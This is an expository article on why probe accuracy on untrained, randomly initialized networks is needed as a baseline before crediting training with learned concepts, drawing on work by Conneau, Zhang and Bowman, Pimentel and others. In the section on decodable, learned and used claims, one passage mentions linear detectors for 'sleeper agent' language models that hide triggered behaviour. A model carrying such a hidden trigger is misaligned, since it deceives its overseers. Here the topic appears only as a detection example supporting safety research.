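# Untrained and Randomly Initialized Networks as Baselines for Concept-Probing Claims

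## What a concept probe measures and why it needs a comparison

A concept probe is a small statistical model that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to predict a property people have named, such as whether a word is a noun, whether a photograph shows stripes, or which colour of piece stands on a square of a game board. These properties are the "concepts", and researchers supply them as labels on examples. Probing is popular in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside networks, because it takes little compute and works on almost any network. But the results are hard to interpret, because probes often score well on networks that have had no training at all, and sometimes on the raw input without any network.

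### Networks before and after training

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative value with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, which become the next layer's input. The chain starts from pixel values for a photograph and from embeddings for text. A language model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every word or word piece in its vocabulary, and it first looks up the embedding for each one in the sentence. At that point "bank" has the same embedding whether it refers to a river or to money. Later layers mix in information from the neighbouring words. People also use "embedding" more loosely, for one list of numbers that summarises a whole sentence, image or molecule.

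Before training begins, the software sets the network's weights to random numbers. This is called random initialization. Training then changes those numbers in many small steps, each meant to reduce the network's error on its task, such as predicting the next word. An untrained network has the same architecture as the network under study (the same layers, widths and wiring), but its weights are still at their random starting values. It is useless for the task, but it still turns every input into activations, and a researcher can train a probe on them as easily as on a trained network's activations.

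### How a probing experiment runs

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes on image networks to thermometers, because a researcher can use them to take readings at every layer without changing the network. Work on text began slightly earlier. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces it to 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

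Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the difference between nouns and other words. She freezes the model's weights, runs the model on sentences in which people have marked every word as a noun or not, and records the activations h at one layer for each word. She then trains a classifier, called a probe, on some of the pairs of h and label. A linear probe, the most common kind, computes softmax(Wh + b). For each class, it adds a constant to a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function converts the results into probabilities. Training changes only W and b. She then scores the probe on held-out words, which were not used in training. If the property is a quantity, such as the latitude of a city, she trains a regressor instead of a classifier, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

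The probing procedure has hardly changed in ten years. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects a sentence into a model's activations and trains a nine-way logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to identify the sentence from a later layer while the model's weights stay fixed. For one experiment, the paper groups trials by source passage before splitting them into training and held-out sets. Without this grouping, a probe can score too high on the held-out trials by recognising material from the training set.

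Belinkov writes the probe's score as a function of the probe, the network, the network's training data and the labelled data for the probe. A headline like "the model encodes part of speech" mentions only the network.

Work on images often uses two quantities related to the probe score. A concept activation vector is the direction in activation space along which a linear classifier separates examples of a concept from other examples. A dissection score is the overlap between the image regions where one unit is strongly active and the regions people labelled with a concept.

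### From a score to a claim about learning

Researchers often infer that a model represents a concept because a probe for it scores well, say 95%, and some state this rule outright. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) counts good separation by a linear probe as "evidence that the model has learned the concept". *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks for simple properties of sentences. Belinkov quotes the paper as concluding that, if a classifier for tense succeeds, the encoder is storing readable tense information in its embeddings.

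A probe score of 95% is evidence that the network learned the concept only if the score would have been lower without training, because learning is a change caused by training. If the same probe scores 94% on the network's random starting weights, training accounts for one percentage point.

A network with fixed weights computes its activations from the input alone, so a layer can preserve or lose information about the input but cannot add any. Alain and Bengio state this formally with the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If X is the concept label, Y the input and Z the activations, then the activations never hold more information about the concept than the input does. A successful probe therefore cannot show that the network added information about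 the concept. This is a strict and slightly odd sense of information, in which the word "Paris" contains the city's latitude only because someone with an atlas could look it up.

Layers do change the form of the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with the image file's raw code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the picture is useful to a person who needs to recognize the lion. A linear probe measures form in this sense, because it tests how well a weighted sum of a layer's activations recovers the concept.

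Random layers also change the form of the information, and sometimes make it easier for a probe to use. Alain and Bengio put probes into a small, untrained image network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the later layers, with the largest drop at the first nonlinear function. Someone who saw only the later layers' 98% accuracy might well have concluded that the network had learned to recognise digits, though it had not yet been trained.

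A more powerful probe makes the problem worse. According to the summary of earlier literature in *Excess Separability* (2026), a sufficiently flexible probe recovers any property computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a declared control.

### Four rungs of comparison

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what the score is compared with. Researchers use four standards of comparison, each including more of the real system than the one before: chance, the raw input, an untrained network, and a trained network.

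Take an invented example. The held-out set has 1,000 words, of which 400 are nouns.

| What the probe has to work with | Correct out of 1,000 | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it always answers "not a noun" | 600 | |
| The identity of the word | 880 | +280 |
| Activations of the untrained network | 900 | +20 |
| Activations of the trained network | 950 | +50 |

Chance accuracy is the accuracy from always predicting the larger class, here 60%. A variant of this baseline is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, after which a sound probe should do no better than guessing.

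The raw-input baseline also accounts for what a probe can learn from the input without any network. "Table" is nearly always a noun and "of" never is, so a probe that sees only the word's identity gives each word its usual label and makes mistakes on words like "run". *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses TF-IDF, a weighted count of the words in a text, as the baseline for one of its probes for moral content, and requires the probe on the model's activations to beat it by at least ten percentage points. *Excess Separability*, which concerns test questions that leak into training data, calls for the strongest classifier that anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. This standard is demanding but good, since a weak raw-input baseline makes everything compared with it look better than it should.

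The untrained network adds the architecture. Its layers use random weights to combine neighbouring words in many ways, and some of those combinations happen to help the probe. The trained network differs from the untrained one only in its weights. The difference between the two networks' probe scores is the training gap, which is five percentage points in the example.

If the researcher had reported only 95% accuracy against a chance level of 60%, a reader would have credited the model with 35 points, even though 30 of them are available without any training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this objection in general terms. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The paper argues that a baseline of random guessing doesn't separate structure the model computes from structure already in the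 input, and that researchers should instead measure how much the trained model improves on a random one.

The steps in the table are differences in score, so they don't show that the trained network's result is 28 parts input, 2 parts architecture and 5 parts training. Their relative sizes depend on the scale. In points, the raw-input step is more than five times the training step. As a share of the errors still left, the two are much closer, since the raw input removes 280 of 400, or 70%, and training removes 50 of 100, or half. A net gain can also hide losses. For example, the probe on the trained network may get 70 words right that the probe on the untrained network missed, but miss 20 that the untrained one got right. The trained network also may not handle the 880 easy words the same way the raw-input probe does.

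The scores do not have to rise from rung to rung. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) covers all four rungs for a network that assembles molecules step by step, trained with drug-likeness as its reward. The researchers fitted linear probes for eleven chemical properties to the network's embeddings of 32,054 molecules. With shuffled labels, the classification probes fell to chance. For drug-likeness, a probe on the trained network's embeddings reached an R² of 0.586, where R² is the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. An untrained copy reached 0.581. The raw input, in this case standard chemical descriptors that software computes from the molecule without a network, scored highest at 0.612. The order changed when the researchers split the data so that no molecular framework appeared in both training and test sets. The descriptors then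 dropped to 0.568, and the trained network came out ahead.

The relevant comparison here is with the untrained copy, and training never improved the probe's score by more than 0.036 on any of the eleven properties. A S and colleagues used only one random initialization and tested it only on the ordinary split. This is limited evidence, though more initializations are unlikely to turn a gap of 0.005 into a finding. They had lost the trained network's weights by then, but they could still run the untrained control because it needs only the architecture.

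Training sometimes makes a larger difference. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, probed a code-writing language model for 164 constructs of the programming language Python, such as the "for" that opens a loop. By design, recognizing the word was not enough, because the probe had to distinguish that use of "for" from the same word in a comment, a string or a name. Accuracy was 0.50 with shuffled labels, a median of 0.653 for the untrained model, and 0.998 for the earliest trained version, so training accounts for most of the accuracy above chance. But the untrained score depends on which part of the model is probed. When Wilam probed the hidden units inside one layer for a smaller set of 31 constructs, the untrained model reached 0.802. After training, around nine in ten constructs score 0.99 or above, so accuracy can no longer be used to rank constructs or training stages.

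### Decodable, learned, used

People who report a probe score may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

The decodability claim is that a probe can predict the concept from the network's activations on held-out examples better than chance. One good probe score against a chance baseline establishes it. A low score does not establish that the concept is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists "low accuracy, therefore not encoded" among the improper uses of probing, since the concept may be there in a form the probe cannot pick up.

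The training claim is that the concept is more decodable because of what the network learned. Supporting it requires showing that a probe decodes the concept better from the trained network than from an untrained one, by a margin too large to be explained by chance in a single random initialization.

The use claim is that the network's own output depends on the information. No probe score can show whether this is true, whatever the baseline, because the researcher fits the probe separately from the network. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, notes that a probe may detect only a correlation between activations and concept. Testing the use claim requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

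None of these claims can substitute for another. A network can learn to represent something without using it; Barez and colleagues call such information "leftover" from earlier processing. A network can also rely on something it never had to learn to represent. For example, a classifier might sort photographs into day and night by their average brightness. Brightness can be decoded from the pixels and from almost any random network, so the training gap is close to zero, yet the classifier depends entirely on brightness. Similarly, training clearly changed the molecule network, since it generates drug-like molecules and its untrained copy cannot, but the properties that A S and colleagues probed did not reflect the change.

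The claim a probe needs to support depends on its purpose. Barez and colleagues describe linear detectors for "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave normally until a hidden trigger appears. The detectors flagged the triggered behaviour almost without error. Detection of this kind only requires that the behaviour be decodable, not an explanation of where that decodability came from.

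## Why a network with random weights yields readable concepts

An untrained network's weights are random but fixed, so the same sentence always produces the same activations. Two different sentences almost never produce identical activations. The network therefore encodes its input in an arbitrary but consistent way, without adding noise. This does not yet explain why a probe as simple as a weighted sum can decode the activations so well.

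### The information is all still there

By the data processing inequality, activations cannot hold more information about a label than the input does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that under a mild assumption they do not hold less either. They considered BERT, a language model from Google that computes each word's activations from the whole sentence, and assumed that no two words in context ever get exactly the same activations. Someone could then, in principle, work backwards from the activations to the sentence. Write S for the sentence, T for the label and BERT⁻¹ for the backward step. Applying the inequality twice gives

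I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S).

The upper and lower bounds are equal, so BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does.

This proof does not depend on training. Pimentel and colleagues note that the assumption would hold even for activations drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, because the chance of drawing the same vector twice is zero. They ignore the rounding that real computers do. Under the same simplification, an untrained copy of BERT should also satisfy the assumption, so a training gap measured in mutual information would be zero for every concept.

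Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the network. The usual reply is that a probe measures how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a fair account of what many researchers mean, but complain that hardly anyone has defined "easy".

Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show why "ease" needs defining. In theory, BERT's activations must hold at least as much information about a word's part of speech as a static word vector does, since the activations determine the word. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors, in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. BERT did slightly worse in six of the languages. For Basque, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, compared with 0.29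 for the probe on fastText. They attributed this theoretically impossible result to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set, so even their powerful probes were partly measuring ease.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information as the amount by which seeing the data reduces the uncertainty of the best predictor in a chosen family, such as all linear classifiers. In its example, intercepted messages in cipher have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader without the key learns nothing from them. Processing can increase usable information, as decrypting the messages does. The paper describes this as invalidating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says instead that the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, so the inequality still stands.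 This seems the better description, since the inequality is only about mutual information.

The reply defends probing well because it gives the score a meaning. But it does not justify crediting a high score to training, because random layers can also make information more usable.

### Random linear maps roughly keep distances

When a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of random weights, a result from 1984 limits the damage. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma concerns n points in a space of any dimension and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. It guarantees a linear map f into k dimensions such that, for every pair of points x and y,

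(1 − ε)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. Rojo and Nguyen (2010), in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, give the standard requirement as k ≥ 24 ln n / (3ε² − 2ε³), and then lower it by at least 13%. Nobody has to search for the map. As *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, a suitably scaled random projection works on the first attempt with high probability if k is slightly larger.

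A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Keeping every distance between 10,000 such photographs within 20% of its original value means ε = 0.2. The denominator is then 0.12 − 0.016 = 0.104, the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, and k is about 2,126. A random matrix can therefore shorten each list to 1.4% of its original length and keep all 50 million distances roughly right. For a million photographs, k rises only to about 3,189.

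The required number of dimensions, k, grows slowly because the chance of a large distortion falls exponentially as k increases. *Using the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma in linear and integer programming* (2015) bounds the chance that a random map distorts a given distance by more than ε at 2e^(−Cε²k), where C is a constant. There are n(n − 1)/2 distances among n points, and the chance that at least one is distorted this much is at most the sum of the separate chances. To keep that sum small, k only has to grow with the logarithm of n, regardless of the number of pixels.

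Random weights therefore keep the rough layout of the data. If striped photographs are well separated from plain ones in the input, they stay separated after the projection, and a linear probe can still tell them apart. Some finer structure also survives, which will matter for sparse autoencoders. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that an input that combines a few elements from a large dictionary still does so after a full-rank linear map.

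A random linear map cannot make a concept easier for a linear probe to read than it is in the raw input, apart from small differences in how well the two probes train on limited data. If R is the random matrix and w the probe's weights, then w·(Rx) = (Rᵀw)·x, so a linear probe on x can compute anything that a linear probe on Rx can.

### Random nonlinear units can make a concept readable

The improvement comes from the nonlinear step. The smallest example uses two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, and the concept "the signs differ", known as XOR. A linear probe computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and answers yes if the result is positive. For the two pairs with equal signs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the weighted terms cancel and the results add up to 2b. The results for the two pairs with different signs also add up to 2b. A correct probe would need the second total to be positive but not the first,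 so no linear probe can get all four pairs right, and the best one gets three.

We now put a layer of four units in front of the probe. Each unit takes a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ and replaces it with zero if it is negative (ReLU). The column headings give the units' weights.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Signs differ? | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | Last two units minus first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
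| (1, 1) | No | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | No | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| (1, −1) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| (−1, 1) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |

The last column is a weighted sum of the four activations, so a linear probe can compute it. Its sign is correct every time, even though no unit was trained on the concept.

These weights were chosen for convenience, but random weights do nearly as well. If all eight are drawn from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero, each unit switches on for exactly two of the four inputs, either the two that share a value of x₁ or the two that share a value of x₂. The four possible pairs are equally likely. A linear probe can read XOR unless all four units switch on for the same pair, which happens with probability 4 × (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 64.

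If the four inputs are equally likely, they carry one bit of mutual information about XOR, but none of it is usable by a linear classifier. The random layer adds no information, but it almost always makes the whole bit usable.

The raw-input baseline and the untrained network are therefore not interchangeable. A researcher who compared a trained network's 100% on XOR with a linear probe on the raw input would credit training with 25 percentage points. A comparison with an untrained network would usually reduce that credit to zero. An untrained baseline can also give training too much credit, because random layers lose information. If only the first of the four units is kept, three of the four inputs give an activation of zero, and a probe for the sign of x₁ drops from 100% on the raw input to 75%. If a trained network keeps that sign readable, it scores 25 points above its untrained copy,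 even though the sign was already readable from the raw input.

Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network shows the same mechanism on real images. They placed probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step, so they could see which operation reduced probe error. The error fell most sharply at the first ReLU, as expected, since the convolution just before it is linear and cannot help a linear probe. However, this is only one small network on an easy dataset.

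### Architecture brings neighbouring inputs together

Many concepts depend on more than one pixel or one word. A stripe is a relation between nearby pixels, and whether "love" is a noun depends on the words around it. A network with random weights can expose such concepts only if its architecture combines the relevant inputs, which standard architectures do before any training.

A convolutional network applies the same weights to each small patch of an image. A filter with random weights responds to some arbitrary pattern of light and dark, so its activations map where that pattern occurs. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) summarizes two early results from vision research. Jarrett and colleagues found in 2009 that a linear combination of features from a random one-layer convolutional network performed comparably to fully trained networks, and Saxe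 and colleagues found in 2011 that training improved performance less than changing the architecture did. Both results predate the large trained image networks of the following decade, so they are better evidence that architecture matters than of how small the gap between random and trained networks is today.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running state h. Leaving out the nonlinear function, the update is hₜ = Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ, where xₜ is the current item. Substituting the formula into itself gives

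hₜ = Uxₜ + WUxₜ₋₁ + W²Uxₜ₋₂ + …

The state is a sum of all the items so far, each multiplied by a different random matrix. If the state is wide enough, a linear probe can often separate the previous word's term from the others. This is why probes can recover neighbouring words even from random LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network.

Engineers use the readable features of random networks in a method called reservoir computing. They feed data into a fixed random system, the reservoir, and train only a simple readout on its internal state. In an echo state network, the reservoir is a random recurrent network, and the designer scales the recurrent weights W so that the influence of old inputs fades. Training a linear readout on this reservoir is the same procedure as training a linear probe on an untrained recurrent network. The readout performance that an engineer tries to maximize is therefore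 also the baseline for someone who wants to know what a trained network has learned.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, mix words through attention, in which each word's new activations include a weighted average of vectors computed from other words. They also have residual connections, which add a layer's result to its input instead of replacing it. Alain and Bengio write this for an image network as mapping x to x + r(x). After many layers, a word's activations are therefore its original embedding plus everything the layers have added. In an untrained transformer, each word has its own random embedding, so a probe can still identify the word in later layers, provided that the additions don't obscure it.

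A word's identity alone is enough to predict much of its grammatical labeling. In the English data that Pimentel and colleagues used, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. A probe given only the word's identity reduced this to 0.64 bits, an 82% reduction, and a probe on trained BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, a 94% reduction. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words and depend more on context, the reductions were 70% and 90%. A path that carries only word identity could therefore in principle supply most of BERT's score on either task. But a random vector contains no information about a word's properties, so it doesn't help the probe label words that were absent from its training set.

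### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A probe can also look successful because it has so many activations to fit the labels with. N points in d dimensions can be labelled yes or no in 2^N ways. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many of these labellings a linear classifier can fit perfectly, assuming that the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent.

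Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Suppose a flat boundary separates the yes points from the no points. If such a boundary can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny nudge puts the point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d − 1) of the old labellings are of the doubling kind. Hence C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), and working this through gives

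C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)],

where (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a.

The XOR example fits the formula. The constant b gives the probe on the raw input a third dimension, so with four points it can fit 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two it misses are XOR and its opposite. With the four ReLU units, d is 4 and the probe can fit all 16. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) explains that the same count applies after any fixed nonlinear map, with d as the number of outputs, again provided that the mapped points are in general position. A wide random layer therefore lets a linear probe fit more labellings than a narrow input does.

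The share of labellings that a linear classifier can fit is 100% as long as N is no larger than d, and exactly half at N = 2d. For wide layers the change around that point is abrupt. Many mid-sized language models, including the smaller BERT, have 768 activations per word. Orhan's approximation then gives these shares:

| Labelled examples | Share of all labellings that a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
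| 768 | 100% |
| 1,400 | 99.99% |
| 1,536 | 50% |
| 1,700 | 0.003% |

A linear probe trained on 1,000 words will almost certainly fit their labels perfectly, whether the network is trained or untrained and whether the labels are parts of speech or random.

This fact about the training set does not by itself explain why probes on untrained networks do well on held-out examples. If the labels were coin flips, the probe would score 100% on its training words and 50% on new ones. Häberle and Bölcskei separately ask whether a fitted labelling determines the label of the next point or leaves both labels possible. Orhan's derivation answers this for points in general position, because a labelling leaves both possible when its boundary can pass through the new point. The share of such labellings is C(N, d − 1)/C(N, d), which is practically one for 1,000 points in 768 dimensions, so for almost every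 labelling, fitting all 1,000 words perfectly does not determine the label of the next word.

Held-out accuracy has to come from labels that follow the structure of the input. Similar photographs tend to have the same label, and so do repeated uses of the same word. Random layers tend to keep similar inputs close together, so what the probe learns from one example also applies to similar ones.

That same structure breaks the assumption of general position. Because every occurrence of "bank" has the same embedding, no probe on the embedding layer can give two of them different labels. Häberle and Bölcskei extended Cover's theory to data made of low-dimensional pieces. In their result, half the labellings are impossible when the number of points is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans. If a network's 768 activations stayed within a single 100-dimensional subspace, the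 threshold would be 200 examples instead of 1,536.

### What random transformers can compute

So far the random layers have only passed on the input in a more or less convenient form. Zhong and Andreas asked whether they can also perform computations such as addition. They froze the layers of small two-layer transformers at their random starting weights and trained only the input embeddings and the output matrix that turns activations into a prediction.

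At a width of 1,024, random transformers scored 100% on all four algorithmic tasks that Zhong and Andreas tried: adding two numbers modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, looking up the value that followed a marker earlier in a sequence, and checking whether brackets balance. A fully trained LSTM of the same width scored 53% on the ten-digit sums. The random transformers needed to be wide to do this well. At a width of 16, they scored 1.3% on modular addition, while fully trained transformers scored 97.2%.

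Zhong and Andreas also ran a check that is more informative about probing. They left the input embeddings random as well and trained only the output matrix, which amounts to a linear probe on a fully random network, a setup they identify as reservoir computing. It mostly failed, with accuracy of 17.7% on the lookup task and 27.3% on ten-digit addition. On modular addition, it scored 47.9% on the training examples but 0.4% on new ones, about what guessing among 199 answers would give, so the readout had memorised a good part of its training set without learning anything about addition. It did well only on the bracket task, where its 92.3% accuracy equalled the median score of fully trained transformers of that width.

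A random network lets a linear probe read only some of the concepts that can be computed from an input, mainly those that depend on what the input contains or on simple combinations of nearby items. If a probe decoded the sum modulo 199 from a trained transformer with 100% accuracy on new pairs, this untrained baseline would be close to zero, so nearly the whole score would be a difference between the trained and untrained networks.

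Zhong and Andreas found that training the embeddings helps so much because it steers the activations into a small part of the available space where the random layers already compute something useful. In the modular addition models, the ten most important directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 42% in fully trained models. The learned embeddings also arranged the numbers in circles, as fully trained transformers do on this task.

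Random transformers perform worse when a task needs many dimensions. When Zhong and Andreas trained random transformers of width 512 to imitate other small transformers, the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. Random transformers memorised under 5% of a table of arbitrary associations, while fully trained ones memorised 80%. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 produced largely grammatical but rambling text and predicted words about as well as a fully trained one of width 32.

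*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a transformer reproduce a kernel estimator even when all its weights, including the embeddings, are random. A kernel estimator is a classical method that predicts a value by averaging known values, giving nearby ones more weight. The prompt serves the same purpose as the trained embeddings in Zhong and Andreas's work. Both methods fit the input to the random layers, which an ordinary probing experiment on an untrained network does not do.

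## Probe accuracy on untrained text and speech encoders

In 2018, language researchers studying what sentence encoders learn from different training tasks included untrained networks as a low baseline. The untrained networks scored high, and in some comparisons the trained networks scored lower.

### Ten sentence tasks

Conneau and colleagues probed sentence encoders, which turn a sentence of any length into a single list of numbers. They trained each of three architectures in seven ways: translating into French, German or Finnish; repeating the input sentence; writing out its parse tree; producing the next sentence of a book (skip-thought); and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (inference). They left an eighth copy of each architecture untrained. For each of ten probing tasks, they trained a small probe on 100,000 labelled sentences and tested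 it on 10,000 others.

The untrained copy did best overall when the encoder was a BiLSTM with max pooling. In this architecture, two LSTMs process the sentence in opposite directions, and the encoder keeps each unit's highest activation across the sentence. The table gives probe accuracy in percent for four versions of this encoder and for a plain average of the sentence's word vectors.

| Task | Average of word vectors | Untrained | Inference | Skip-thought | French translation |
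|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 91.6 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 35.7 | 58.3 |
| Sentence length | 66.6 | 73.3 | 71.7 | 66.0 | 80.1 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 37.1 | 46.2 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 51.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 68.1 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 81.9 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped? | 50.8 | 70.6 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 73.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.5 |
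| Subject singular or plural | 82.1 | 85.8 | 80.7 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| Object singular or plural | 79.8 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 89.1 |
| One word replaced? | 54.2 | 73.3 | 62.1 | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| Two clauses swapped? | 54.8 | 68.3 | 66.8 | 71.0 | 75.4 |

On all ten tasks, the untrained encoder beat the encoder trained on inference, and on five it beat the one trained on skip-thought. On word content, the task in the top row, it beat all seven trained versions. The encoder trained to repeat its input scored only 17.5% on this task, and the one trained to write parse trees scored 10.3%. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the repeating encoder may store the words in a form too complex for their probe to decode. A simple classifier using weighted word counts scored 97.8%, so the input did contain the information. The training gap on this task is negative because training made the words harder to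 decode.

Conneau and colleagues hold that a successful tense classifier shows that an encoder stores readable tense information. Their untrained encoder scored 89.2% on the tense task, about the same as the average of word vectors and within 1.7 points of every trained version that scored higher. They explain that the task is easy because verbs in the same sentence tend to share a tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common one. A probe can therefore succeed by counting past-tense verbs, without identifying the main verb.

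Training on translation seems to teach the encoder something about sentence structure. The encoder trained on French translation scored about 10 points higher than the untrained one at identifying top-level phrases and 7 points higher at identifying whether the object was singular or plural. Training on parse trees produced larger gains, but Conneau and colleagues discount them because they used the same automatic parser to create both the training data and many of the probing labels.

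The untrained encoder's high accuracy also depended on its architecture. When the BiLSTM output only its last state instead of each unit's highest activation, the untrained copy's accuracy on word content fell from 88.8% to 43.8%, below four of the seven trained versions. An untrained convolutional encoder scored 47.5% on top-level phrases, while all its trained versions scored at least 63.9%.

All of these encoders, including the untrained ones, received fastText word vectors that other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of training the encoder and does not measure how much the word vectors contribute.

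### From 71.6% to 92.5% on supertags

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used a purer baseline, with random word embeddings too. They compared LSTMs with nearly the same architecture, trained on the same kind of news text for language modelling, translation, skip-thought or repeating the input. They then froze each network and trained a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on the activations for each word.

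The probes performed two labelling tasks on *Wall Street Journal* text, part-of-speech tagging with 45 labels and the harder CCG supertagging with 1,327. Each supertag describes how a word combines with its neighbours. In "Soon she was running the office", the supertag of "running" marks it as a verb that takes a noun phrase on each side. A sentence's supertags nearly determine its parse, so a high score looks like good evidence that the network has learned syntax.

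| What the tagger has to work with | Supertags correct | Gain in points | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word's most frequent tag | 71.6% | | |
| First layer of a random LSTM | 85.4% | 13.8 | 49% |
| Language model trained on 1 million sentences | 92.5% | 7.1 | 49% |
| Language model trained on 63 million sentences | 93.1% | 0.6 | 8% |

The random LSTM accounts for about two thirds of the accuracy gain, in percentage points, between the word baseline and the language model trained on a million sentences. However, the random layer and the training each remove the same proportion of the errors that remained before that step.

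The random LSTM's 13.8-point gain over the word baseline comes from neighbouring words, which the probe can still recover after random recurrence. A probe on the LSTM's random embeddings, before any recurrence, scored 71.6%, exactly the word baseline. Another random initialization of the LSTM scored similarly, at 85.3%. The gains were smaller on parts of speech, where the word baseline scored 89.9%, the random LSTM 93.8% and the language model trained on a million sentences 96.4%.

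Some trained networks scored lower than the random one. Skip-thought encoders trained on a million sentences reached 81.0% or 84.4% on supertags, depending on the variant, and needed more text to surpass the random network. All eight encoders trained to repeat their input also scored lower than the random network, at 82.5% to 84.5%, although they could reproduce sentences almost perfectly. Reproducing a sentence requires storing it but not analyzing it.

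The comparison with a left-to-right language model is more misleading, because only the random LSTM read each sentence in both directions and so had access to the words after the one being tagged. Even after training on 63 million sentences, the left-to-right model scored 84.9% on supertags, half a point below the random LSTM. The fair baseline would be an untrained LSTM that also reads only from left to right, which would presumably score lower.

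Earlier work on translation models had found parts of speech easier to read from the first layer than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern in an untrained LSTM, with probe accuracy of 93.7% on the first layer and 90.5% on the second. A difference between layers can therefore come from the architecture as well as from training, so claims that a property sits in a particular layer need a comparison with an untrained copy at every layer.

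### Fewer labels, larger gaps

Zhang and Bowman repeated the experiment with smaller training sets for the probe, and the random LSTM's advantage disappeared. The table shows supertagging accuracy for the best layer of each network.

| Share of labelled sentences used | Word baseline | Random LSTM | Language model, 1 million sentences | Training gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 92.5% | 7.1 |
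| 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 89.4% | 12.4 |
| 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 82.8% | 20.8 |

With 1% of the labels (a few hundred sentences), the probe on the random LSTM did slightly worse on supertags than a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. The gap was much larger on parts of speech, where the probe scored 74.5% and the baseline 81.8%. The probe on the language model also lost some accuracy, but on supertags it lost less than half as much as the probe on the random LSTM.

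Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the random LSTM was memorising which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words. A random network's activations encode which words are adjacent, so a probe can do this with enough labelled text. With few labels, most of the combinations it is tested on are new. A trained network may give similar activations to words used in similar ways, so the probe would need far fewer examples.

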